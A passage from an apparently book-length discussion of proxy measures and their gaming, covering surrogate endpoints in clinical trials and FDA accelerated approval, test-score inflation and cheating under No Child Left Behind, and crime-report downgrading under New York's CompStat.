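ACCORD, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes, resembles the hospital cases more closely because it tested a target rather than a drug. The target was for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Doctors aimed for below 6 per cent in half of the 10,251 patients, using whatever combination of medicines it took, and for 7.0 to 7.9 per cent in the rest. The intensive group reached 6.4 per cent and the standard group 7.5, according to *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*. But 257 patients in the intensive group died, against 203 in the standard group, and the researchers ended intensive treatment about two years early, as *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic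 control and cardiovascular risk* reports.

Dangerously low blood sugar is an obvious possible cause of the extra deaths, since 16.2 per cent of the intensive group had a severe episode, compared with 5.1 per cent of the standard group. But the evidence is mixed. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* notes that later analyses of ACCORD linked death to other factors, including high HbA1c at the start and nerve damage. One reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, adjusted for patients who switched treatment and estimated that intensive treatment prevented deaths. That result depends on a statistical model as well as on random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than the original count of deaths.

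In another large trial, ADVANCE, the intensive group also reached an HbA1c of 6.4 per cent, and deaths were 7 per cent lower than in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be chance. The same HbA1c level can therefore accompany different results, depending on the patients and how doctors treat them to reach it. HbA1c is a better proxy for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, than for deaths. Strict control reduced this damage in UKPDS, a British trial in people with newly diagnosed diabetes.

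### Proxies that held up

LDL cholesterol has a much better record than HDL. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (1994), 4,444 patients with heart disease took either the statin simvastatin or a placebo for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35 per cent, and 182 patients who took it died, against 256 on placebo. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010) pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each reduction of one millimole per litre in LDL, deaths from all causes fell by 10 per cent and major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about a fifth. According to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*, drugs that lower LDL in other ways have also had positive results, which makes it more likely that the benefit comes from the fall in LDL.

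HIV researchers found a good proxy after an earlier one had proved unreliable. The earlier proxy was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial (1994), 1,749 infected people without symptoms either started the drug zidovudine at once or waited until they fell ill. Those who started at once had higher CD4 counts throughout but did not live longer. Their three-year survival was 92 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for those who waited.

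Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, proved more reliable. The ACTG 320 trial (1997) compared two older drugs with a three-drug combination that suppressed the virus much more strongly. It followed 1,156 patients for a median of 38 weeks. Eight patients on three drugs and 18 on two died. Six per cent of those on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of those on two.

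The evidence for blood pressure is the most extensive. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad and colleagues, 2016) pooled 123 trials with 613,815 participants. Each reduction of 10 millimetres of mercury in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, cut major cardiovascular events by 20 per cent and deaths by 13 per cent. A demanding target can also reduce deaths. In SPRINT (2015), doctors aimed for a systolic pressure below 120 in half of 9,361 patients at high risk and below 140 in the rest. The lower target led to more fainting and kidney injury but fewer deaths (155 against 210).

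The proxy improved in all six trials below, but deaths fell in only three. Because the trials lasted for different lengths of time, the death rates are comparable only within a row.

| Trial | Change in the proxy | Died on the treatment | Died in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Extra heartbeats suppressed | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| ILLUMINATE | HDL cholesterol up 72% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| ACCORD | HbA1c of 6.4%, against 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
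| Scandinavian simvastatin study | LDL cholesterol down 35% | 8.2% | 11.5% |
| ACTG 320 | Viral load much lower | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| SPRINT | Systolic pressure of 121, against 136 | 3.3% | 4.5% |

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined when a surrogate can be trusted. Under his definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a valid test of whether a drug affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This requires that the surrogate predict the outcome and that the drug's whole effect on the outcome pass through the surrogate. So once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our estimate of the risk of death.

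In an invented example, 4 per cent of patients with low cholesterol die and 8 per cent of those with high cholesterol, whichever treatment they take. A drug gives three-quarters of its users low cholesterol, compared with a quarter of those on placebo. Death rates are then 5 per cent on the drug and 7 per cent on placebo, and the lower cholesterol accounts for the whole difference. If the drug also has a side effect that kills another three in every hundred users, cholesterol improves just as much, but the death rate on the drug rises to 8 per cent, higher than on placebo. Prentice's condition then fails, because patients with low cholesterol die at a rate of 7 per cent if they take the drug and 4 per cent if they don't.

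The heart-rhythm drugs failed in this way. Extra beats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart by some other route, and that effect killed more people than suppressing the beats saved, if it saved any. Torcetrapib seems to have failed both because it had harmful side effects and because raising HDL probably did little to protect anyone. HIV drugs are close to the opposite case, because the virus causes the disease and suppressing it removes most of the danger.

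The condition, read strictly, would rule out nearly every surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes it as important in concept but of limited practical use. Even statins do not meet it, because they sometimes damage muscle and slightly raise the risk of diabetes. They still save lives because these harms are small compared with the benefit of lower LDL.

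A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for the next. Niacin lowers LDL and raises HDL cholesterol, but adding it to statins did not reduce deaths in two large trials. In the ALLHAT trial, doxazosin lowered blood pressure almost as well as an older drug, but patients taking it were about twice as likely to develop heart failure. Researchers could discover this only by recording patients' illnesses and deaths.

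### Cancer drugs and accelerated approval

Regulators sometimes approve a drug before a trial has shown that it benefits patients. *Modern Clinical Trials* recounts that the FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, after the HIV/AIDS crisis had made it clear that people with fatal diseases could not wait for conventional trials. A company may sell a drug if its effect on a surrogate measure is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit, after which the FDA may convert the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, the company may have to withdraw the drug for that use.

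More than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020 were for cancer drugs. The usual surrogate is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. Of these, 86 were originally based on a response rate, and 70 rested on trials with no comparison group. Such approvals continue. OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026) includes an injection for head and neck cancer that received accelerated approval on a response rate of 42 per cent, with the confirmatory trial under way.

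The most recent count, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), covers 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, with each use of a drug counted separately. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30, while the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33. So 30 per cent of all the approvals had a proven survival benefit, or 47 per cent of those with a known result. The FDA had converted 51 of the 90 to regular approval, but only 25 of these had evidence of longer survival, and the other 26 were converted on the basis of surrogates again.

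A drug can also be worthwhile because it makes patients feel better, but researchers often fail to check. Tibau and colleagues found quality-of-life results for only 35 of their 102 approvals, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up and found that in 43 per cent of them the drug had been shown to help patients live longer or better (Axios, *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit*, 2024).

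*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats a missing trial as a failure, and puts the share at 69 per cent among approvals with reported results. But counting only the 29 approvals that the FDA had converted to regular approval also gives 69 per cent. If they calculated it that way, the figure leaves out the ten withdrawn approvals that RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, listed in its account of the earlier study.

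The case for early access is that some patients would otherwise die waiting. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that the programme brings important drugs to patients about three years sooner. Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65, received drugs early and gained 76,164 years of life, an average of about five months each. A study by To and colleagues compared patients' records for 23 approvals and found longer survival with 15 of them and significantly shorter survival with none. Three of the four researchers worked for Genentech, which makes cancer drugs. The study also compared many of the patients with people treated up to five years earlier, when care was different, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

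The gains averaged five months but were uneven. Naci and colleagues estimate that three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the years of life gained. Nearly half the patients took drugs for uses where trials found no survival benefit, and 17 per cent took them for uses that companies later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. The estimate leaves out harm from side effects. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* cites earlier findings that drugs approved by faster routes more often need safety warnings or similar action later.

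These figures support quicker confirmation more than they support ending early access. The best drugs tend to be confirmed sooner. In the study by Tibau and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.2 years for drugs that extended survival and 3.7 years for the rest. It took 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of approval and 5.6 years when it was not. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require that such trials be under way before approval. According to Axios, the time from approval to withdrawal also fell, from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023.

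The trend in conversions is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that the wait for full approval lengthened over the same decade, from 1.6 years to 3.6. *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* (Jenei, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) found that it shortened from 4.3 years to 2.3, but over the whole period from 1992 to 2024.

Accelerated approval at least requires companies to check the proxy afterwards, whereas regular approval does not usually require them to show later that patients live longer or feel better. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended existing drugs to new uses on the basis of proxies, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

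## Test scores and school accountability in the United States

When the United States began penalising schools for low test scores, it already had a second test that carried no rewards for schools. Comparing results on the two tests gives a rough idea of how much of the reported progress was real. This comparison is useful because governments rarely run a randomised trial before setting schools a target.

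The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third grade (about age eight) to eighth grade, and once in high school. Each state chose its own test and its own pass mark, called proficiency. The proxy was the share of pupils who passed. The target for that share rose over time and was due to reach 100 per cent in 2014, and each school had to meet it both overall and for groups such as poor pupils. As Schwartz (2026) explains in *The U.S. Is in a ‘Learning Recession.’ Is NCLB’s End to Blame?*, schools that repeatedly fell short had to offer pupils transport to a better school or undergo a major restructuring. Some also faced the threat of closure.

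The independent check is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test often called the Nation's Report Card. Every two years, about 1,750 pupils from around 100 schools in each state take it in each subject and grade, according to *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and schools do not receive scores, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it. NAEP results can show whether pupils learned mathematics or only learned to pass the state exam, but not whether the learning benefited them later.

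### Gains in mathematics but not in reading

The law covered every state at once, which left no unaffected states for comparison. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The impact of No Child Left Behind on student achievement*, instead compared states that already had their own accountability systems, where the law changed less, with states that did not. They measured how far each group's NAEP scores after 2002 departed from their earlier trend, then subtracted one departure from the other, much as Propper and colleagues had done with English and Scottish waiting times.

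By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 59th percentile. Both weak and strong pupils gained. Eighth-grade mathematics scores also improved, especially among groups that had traditionally scored low. But Dee and Jacob found no evidence of a gain in fourth-grade reading.

The mathematics estimate may be too low, because the law also put some new pressure on the comparison states. It could also be too high or too low if something else changed around 2002 in only one group of states. Even so, it is good evidence that a target improved the underlying outcome, because schools had no reason to game the test behind it.

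Some of the gain probably came from extra resources. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (2010), Dee and Jacob found that school districts spent more in response to the law, without matching federal money, and moved lesson time towards the tested subjects. A Utah teacher who returned to her old school in 2009 told Schwartz that the district had hired tutors and consultants because the school was close to missing its target.

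Critics objected that the extra lessons in reading and mathematics took time from social studies and the arts. This is effort diversion, but there is little sign of damage in American history, which NAEP also tests. Eighth-graders' scores in the subject rose by a few points between 2001 and 2014. Losses in art and music would be harder to trace.

### Score inflation

State test scores often rose faster than NAEP scores. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, has studied this problem, known as score inflation, since before the federal law. One of his main examples is Kentucky, which in the early 1990s rewarded and penalised schools according to their results on the state test, KIRIS. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008). Koretz called the state's gains "bogus". Three years later, Kentucky was still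 reporting higher scores in every subject (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). Texas also reported large gains for minority pupils on its own test in the 1990s, but their NAEP gains were much smaller.

Koretz explains this in another Education Week (2008) article by comparing a test to a political poll. A test samples a small part of what pupils should know, so its result is accurate only if the sample represents the rest. Suppose a curriculum contains 400 skills, the test covers 40 of them, and a pupil knows half of the tested skills and half of the untested ones. The teacher can predict which 40 will be tested and spends the year on them. The pupil masters the 20 tested skills they were missing but forgets 20 untested ones. Their score doubles from 50 to 100 per cent, but they still know 200 skills.

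Matching the test more closely to the official curriculum does not solve this problem, as Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*. All 400 skills in the example belong to the curriculum, but the teacher still has reason to neglect most of them.

Kentucky was an extreme case. Reardon and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, across 26 states, scores on state tests rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005. Their own analysis covers 2009 to 2024 and uses only periods in which a state kept the same test and pass marks. The table shows the average two-year changes, in standard deviations. It leaves out 2019–22, when scores on both tests fell steeply during the pandemic.

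| Period | State tests | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.094 | +0.038 |
| 2011–13 | +0.043 | +0.045 |
| 2013–15 | +0.084 | −0.001 |
| 2015–17 | +0.033 | −0.007 |
| 2017–19 | +0.038 | −0.018 |
| 2022–24 | +0.050 | −0.002 |

The figures for 2013–15 are less reliable than the rest because most states were changing their tests. Over all six periods, state scores rose by an average of 0.060 and NAEP scores by 0.014, so about three-quarters of the reported progress did not appear on NAEP. Reardon and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to score inflation, since state tests follow local curricula more closely and pupils may have learned things that NAEP does not cover. But anyone looking only at state results would have seen steady progress after 2013, when the independent NAEP showed none.

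### Cheating and the pass mark

Teachers can also raise scores by changing pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for this in test records from the third to the seventh grade in Chicago's public schools. They searched for classrooms with two suspicious signs at once. One was a large jump in scores that disappeared the following year, when the pupils had a different teacher. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions after missing easier ones. Either sign could have an innocent cause. For instance, a good teacher also produces large gains, but those gains tend to last.

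Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method would miss a teacher who changed only a few answers. Cheating also became more common after fairly small increases in the stakes.

Chicago's school system then let them test the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under close supervision in spring 2002. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) reports that scores fell steeply in the classrooms the method had flagged for likely cheating, but held up in the comparison classrooms, including those it had identified as well taught. The cheating also harmed pupils directly, because Chicago used test scores to decide who needed summer school, and a child with a falsified score could miss that help.

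A pass mark can distort teaching even when no one cheats. The pass rate does not rise when a pupil improves from very weak to weak, or from good to excellent. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) compared Chicago pupils tested under two new sets of accountability rules, the federal law and a similar 1996 city reform, with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Pupils in the middle of the range improved under both. The weakest pupils did not improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

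In slides from 2012, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher who explained how this happened: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teachers also crossed off those who would have passed the test the next day, and concentrated on the rest.

This seems to conflict with Dee and Jacob's finding that weak pupils gained across the country. Both results can hold if, as Neal and Schanzenbach argue, the effect depends on where the pass mark is set. Where the mark is low, the weakest pupils are close to it and schools give them attention, but in Chicago many of them were far below it. A measure that counted every pupil's improvement would give schools less reason to abandon anyone, although it would do nothing about cheating or predictable questions.

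### Texas pupils in adulthood

Neither higher scores nor gaming establishes whether pupils ended up better or worse off. Deming and Jennings (2012) made this point in *Long-Run Impact of School Accountability On Educational Attainment and Earnings*, and they set out to settle the matter by following pupils into adulthood. The published version is *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues.

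In the 1990s Texas gave every high school one of four ratings: Low Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary. The rating depended mainly on the share of pupils who passed state exams in tenth grade, at about age 16. Each ethnic group and the poor pupils had to meet the standard separately, so one weak group could lower the whole school's rating. The pass rate needed to avoid the lowest rating rose by five percentage points a year, from 25 per cent in 1995 to 50 per cent in 2000.

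Because the standard kept rising and intakes varied, the same school could be at risk of a low rating one year and safe the next. Deming and colleagues used pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds to predict how close each year group would come to each threshold. They compared year groups within the same school, which removes the effect of lasting differences between schools. They used state records to find out which pupils went to college and what they earned at 25.

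Pupils did better on the state exams when their school was at risk of the lowest rating. Years later they were also more likely to have attended college and completed a four-year degree, and they earned more. Teaching to the test alone could hardly have produced these later gains. Koretz had found that scores in the same state and decade were inflated, so a test can exaggerate pupils' progress and still lead some schools to help them.

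Pressure to earn a higher rating had no overall effect on pupils' later lives, but it seriously harmed those with the lowest scores, who got less education and earned less. *When Does Accountability Work?*, the researchers' own summary in Education Next, reports that many of these schools appear to have placed more low-scoring pupils in special education, where their results did not count towards the rating. Schools that did this gamed the rating by choosing whose results counted, and the pupils they excluded were the ones who lost out.

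Two hypothetical schools with 200 pupils each help to explain why one system had both effects. In the first, 80 pupils pass, and the school needs a pass rate of 50 per cent to avoid the lowest rating. It can teach 20 more pupils to pass or exclude 40 who would fail. In the second, 150 pass, and the school needs 80 per cent for a better rating. It can teach 10 more pupils to pass or exclude 13 who would fail. The first school must therefore exclude two pupils to match the effect of one extra pass, while the second must exclude only about 1.3. Reclassifying 13 pupils is also easier to hide than reclassifying 40, and the few who still fail at a good school may be the hardest to teach.

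The harm therefore depended on a rule that Texas could have changed. If the state had counted the results of pupils in special education, schools would have gained nothing by moving pupils there.

### After the pressure eased

The goal of 100 per cent proficiency by 2014 was never realistic, and as the deadline approached, nearly every school risked being labelled a failure. The Obama administration began exempting states from the law's penalties in 2011. According to K-12 Dive, 38 states had waivers for the 2012–13 school year and six more received them over the next two years. In 2015 Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. It kept the annual tests but let states combine scores with other measures, such as school climate, and intervene in far fewer schools.

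Scores rose for more than two decades, then began to decline at about the time of the waivers. The education researcher Sean Reardon says in Turner (2026), *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID*, that the average fourth-grader in 2013 could do the mathematics of the average sixth-grader in 1990. *Why U.S. Test Scores Are in a ‘Generation-Long Decline’* (Miller, Paris and Mervosh, 2026) reports that reading scores in 2025 were lower than a decade earlier in 83 per cent of school districts with data, and mathematics scores were lower in 70 per cent.

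Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and Dartmouth revived the argument over accountability in May 2026 with the Education Scorecard's *From Learning Recession to Learning Recovery*. They suspect that weaker accountability and the spread of social media caused the decline in test scores. Thomas Kane, one of the Harvard researchers, compares the waivers to turning off a smoke alarm. The pattern of losses partly supports his view, because weak pupils gained from the federal law and have since lost the most. Between 2013 and 2019, eighth-grade mathematics scores at the 10th percentile fell by 0.17 standard deviations, while the strongest pupils' scores mostly held steady, according to a summary of Wyckoff's *Puzzling Over Declining Academic Achievement*.

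But scores fell by similar amounts in states with and without waivers. The Scorecard researchers reply that accountability was collapsing in both groups, because failure carried no stigma once nearly every school was failing. That is plausible, but it leaves no states where the pressure clearly continued, so researchers cannot test the effect of removing it the way Dee and Jacob tested the effect of applying it. Kane himself says that it is harder to show that accountability played a role "on the way down".

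Reading scores are a bigger problem for his explanation. Dee and Jacob found that the law did not improve fourth-grade reading, so ending it should not have lowered reading scores much, yet they have fallen in more districts than mathematics scores have. History scores fell too, as the education researcher Martin West points out in Education Week (2025), although the federal law never set a target for history. If schools had simply stopped favouring the tested subjects, history scores should have risen.

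The American Enterprise Institute's *Testing Theories of Why* (2025) found that adults' scores on international tests have also declined, in much the same pattern as pupils' scores, which suggests that something outside schools is at least partly responsible. Wyckoff considers five possible causes, including phones, and concludes that none explains the decline alone. He cites evidence that spending cuts after the 2008 recession account for about a quarter of the fall in eighth-grade mathematics scores between 2009 and 2019.

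It is also unclear how much pressure the reforms removed. Harry Feder, who leads FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, told K-12 Dive that test-based accountability still exists. The gap between state and NAEP scores is consistent with his view, since it was no smaller after 2013 than in the previous four years. The lighter system does not seem to have helped the schools marked for improvement, either. *The Implications of No Child Left Behind’s Waivers for Contemporary School Improvement* (2026) reports that, in states with waivers, these schools did slightly worse than other schools, by 0.044 standard deviations.

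In 2013 Mississippi passed a law that required schools to teach reading through phonics and other research-backed methods, trained teachers in them, and made most third-graders who failed a reading test repeat the year. By 2019 its fourth-graders' NAEP reading scores had risen by about ten points, while the national average had slipped. In 2024 the state's fourth-graders ranked seventh in the country, and first after adjustment for pupils' backgrounds, according to Education Next's *Hard Lessons from the New NAEP Results*.

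Mississippi's example can support either side. The state improved while federal pressure was weakening, so that pressure was not essential. But it had introduced its own demanding target and training to help teachers meet it, and it is unclear from the results how much each contributed. Making weak readers repeat third grade may also have raised the fourth-grade average, because those pupils were a year older when they took the test. Wider evidence suggests that the improvement came from the teaching. Turner reports that all seven states whose reading scores improved between 2022 and 2025 had adopted comprehensive reforms of this kind, as had Washington, D.C., and that none of the states that lacked them in January 2024 improved.

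The most recent national results are mixed. Mahnken (2026), in *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens*, reports that nine-year-olds' average scores have risen four points since 2022, with struggling pupils making some of the largest gains. Thirteen-year-olds made no such progress. The nine-year-olds improved without a return of the old federal penalties, but the two groups were at different stages of schooling when the pandemic closed classrooms, and Education Week (2026) cautions that NAEP cannot identify the cause.

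## Reported crime and police performance

Police officers write the records from which their own department's crime figures come. If managers judge them by those figures, officers can improve them by preventing crime or by recording less of it, and the total looks the same either way. Most departments have no way to distinguish the two that is equivalent to NAEP, the American school test whose scores teachers cannot change. Sparrow (2015) reports in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* that only a few departments regularly survey the public.

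CompStat, short for "compare statistics", tied police commanders' careers more closely to crime counts. William Bratton introduced it in 1994 as New York's police commissioner. Every week, staff counted and mapped the crimes reported in each precinct. Precinct commanders then had to answer for their numbers at often combative meetings with the department's leaders. The most important counts were of index crimes, a group of serious offences that includes murder, rape, robbery, burglary and the more valuable thefts. In *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) quote a retired officer who called CompStat "the big thing for commanders keeping their positions and getting promoted".

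CompStat's up-to-date maps show commanders where to send officers, which could prevent crime even if nobody's career depended on the crime totals. Its meetings turn those totals into a target. Other cities copied the maps and meetings together, so their effects are hard to separate. In a 2011 survey of police agencies, 79 per cent of the 166 that replied were using CompStat.

### How an offence leaves the count

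An offence can disappear from the index figures at several points between the victim's call and the published total.

1. An officer declines to take a report. Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York officer, secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who were unwilling to come to the station.
2. The officer records a lesser offence. A burglary becomes criminal trespass, or a robbery becomes a minor theft and a minor assault, neither of which is an index crime.
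3. The officer undervalues the stolen goods. In New York, stealing a $1,200 laptop from a parked car is grand larceny, an index crime. If the report values the laptop at $900, the theft drops out of the index. It also drops out if the officer records the laptop as lost property.
4. A supervisor changes the report afterwards, or enters several offences as one.
5. Detectives declare the complaint "unfounded", meaning that they believe no crime took place.

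Some of these decisions are correct, since people do lose laptops and some complaints are false. This makes manipulation hard to detect from the statistics alone, and victims rarely find out how the police classified their case.

Downgrading can also put people in danger. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) describes a series of sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002 that police recorded as trespassing and other misdemeanours. The attacker grew bolder over two months. Police discovered the pattern only after they had caught him and he had confessed, when a detective reviewed the precinct's complaints. CompStat's maps were meant to reveal such patterns, but they could not show assaults that officers had recorded as something else.

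### How far crime fell in New York

The department reported that index crime had fallen by almost 80 per cent since 1990. The table compares some police figures with hospital records. The police figures come from The Society Pages, a sociology website, and the hospital figures from Eterno and colleagues.

| Measure | Period | Change | Could police easily alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides | 1993–2009 | −76% | No, because a killing usually leaves a body |
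| Car thefts | 1993–2009 | −90% | No, because owners need a police report to claim on insurance |
| Grand larceny | 1993–2009 | −55% | Yes, by undervaluing the goods |
| Emergency visits for assault | 1999–2006 | +90% | No |
| Emergency visits for gun assault | 1999–2006 | +129% | No |

The two police figures that are hardest to falsify fell the most. In *The City That Became Safe* (2011), the criminologist Franklin Zimring compared the police count of homicides with the health department's death records, and the police count of car thefts with insurers' records, and found that each pair matched closely. Surveys of victims, which don't rely on police records, also appear to show a large fall in burglary.

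If undervaluing stolen goods had been the main reason for the reported improvement, grand larceny should have fallen faster than car theft, but it fell much more slowly. Inflation weakens this evidence, because the $1,000 threshold for grand larceny stayed fixed as prices rose, so each year more thefts counted as grand larceny even if thieves were stealing the same things.

The hospital figures, by contrast, show gun assaults more than doubling between 1999 and 2006, and Eterno and colleagues treat this as a serious challenge to the police record. But the figures include only 224 emergency visits for gun assaults citywide in 1999. New York had more than 600 homicides that year, most of them shootings, and more people survive a gunshot wound than die of one. The hospital records must therefore have missed most victims, and at least part of the later rise could have come from better record-keeping.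 Homicides also fell slightly over the same period, which would be odd if gun assaults had more than doubled.

New York therefore became much safer. The evidence is strongest for homicide and car theft. The size of the fall in assaults and ordinary thefts, where officers have more discretion, is less certain.

### Retired officers and the outside review

John Eterno, a former New York police captain, and the political scientist Eli Silverman first surveyed retired commanders. The New York Times reported that they sent questionnaires to 1,200 retired officers ranked captain or above, in coordination with the union that represented most senior officers. Eterno said that those who had served under CompStat felt "enormous pressure" to downgrade index crimes and less pressure to keep the statistics honest. The police department disputed the findings and method.

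Their second survey, with Arvind Verma, covered all ranks. In 2012 they emailed 4,069 retired officers, and 48 per cent replied. They analysed 1,770 of the replies, grouped by date of retirement. The last three rows show average pressure from managers on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Retired 1981–93 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30% | 35% | 56% |
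| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat also knew of altered reports, so the practice predates CompStat. It seems to have changed little in CompStat's early years, when managers pressed harder for both accurate reports and lower crime. After 2002, the pressure to reduce crime kept rising while the pressure for accuracy fell.

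The survey does not measure how many reports officers altered. It counts an officer who knew of three false reports in a 20-year career the same as one who knew of hundreds, and respondents could include reports they had only heard about from others. Retired officers may also remember recent years better, or resent their last managers. Still, anonymous retirees had little to gain by lying, and the rise from 35 to 56 per cent is large.

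The timing also limits how much of the crime decline could be due to manipulation. Homicides fell from 1,951 in 1993 to about 650 by 2001, nearly nine-tenths of the total fall to 2009, so most of the improvement came before the period in which officers reported the most manipulation. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that defends CompStat, accuses Eterno and Silverman of calling the crime drop a mirage. Eterno and Silverman's surveys support the narrower claim that the department exaggerated a real fall.

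Outsiders waited years to see the records. Two police unions alleged widespread downgrading in March 2004. Mark Pomerantz, a former prosecutor who chaired the mayor's commission on police corruption, then asked to see crime reports. The department refused, the mayor declined to overrule it, and Pomerantz resigned. In 2011, after the press had publicised Schoolcraft's recordings, Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its figures.

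Their report came out in 2013, and both sides found support in it. The reviewers called the auditing programme "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But they also found that some precincts kept making "egregious" errors, which at worst could mean supervisors were complicit. Morganteen (2013) reported that more than 2,000 grand larcenies were missing from the 2009 figures. That is about 5 per cent of the roughly 40,000 recorded that year, enough to turn a small rise into a reported fall but far too few to account for a decline of 55 per cent. The reviewers had no power to compel evidence, and they relied on the department's own audits, which could not count complaints that officers never wrote down. Kelly accepted their recommendations, which included regular outside review.

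### How much of the fall CompStat caused

Homicides in New York peaked in 1990 and had already fallen by more than a tenth before CompStat began in 1994. Crime also fell across the United States in the 1990s, including in cities without CompStat. New York had hired thousands more officers, and its crack cocaine epidemic was fading. Comparing crime in the city before and after 1994 therefore does not separate CompStat's effect from the effects of these other changes. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, concludes that evidence of CompStat's effect on crime is limited because departments usually introduced it together with other reforms.

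Comparing cities that adopted CompStat at different times is more informative. Route Fifty's *More Police, Managed More Effectively, Really Can Reduce Crime* (2015) reports an estimate by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, that a city with a CompStat-style programme has about 10 per cent less crime than an otherwise identical city without one. The estimate applied to homicide as well as to violent and property crime in general.

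The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse reached a less favourable conclusion. She began with a model of an officer who can idle, take on a long investigation that may produce no result, or do routine work with a guaranteed result, such as arresting people for drug possession. A supervisor who checks on the officer cannot tell a stalled investigation from idling and penalises both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer values idling at 10, an investigation at 8 and routine arrests at 6. Without supervision, the officer idles. Now a supervisor checks half the time and takes 10 points from anyone who has nothing to show, so idling is worth only 5. An investigation that fails half the time loses 2.5 points on average and is worth 5.5. Routine arrests always give the officer something to show, so they are still worth 6. The checks end the idling, but they also lead the officer to choose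 routine arrests over investigations, which the officer would otherwise prefer. This is a form of effort diversion, and it can happen even when officers and supervisors both care about serious crime.

Eckhouse then studied 47 large American police departments from 1990 to 2013. She compared each city with itself before and after it adopted CompStat or a similar system, while allowing for changes that affected all cities in a given year. Adoption was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year, about 12 per cent of the typical number. With New York included, the average increase was more than 20,000. She found no fall in serious crime.

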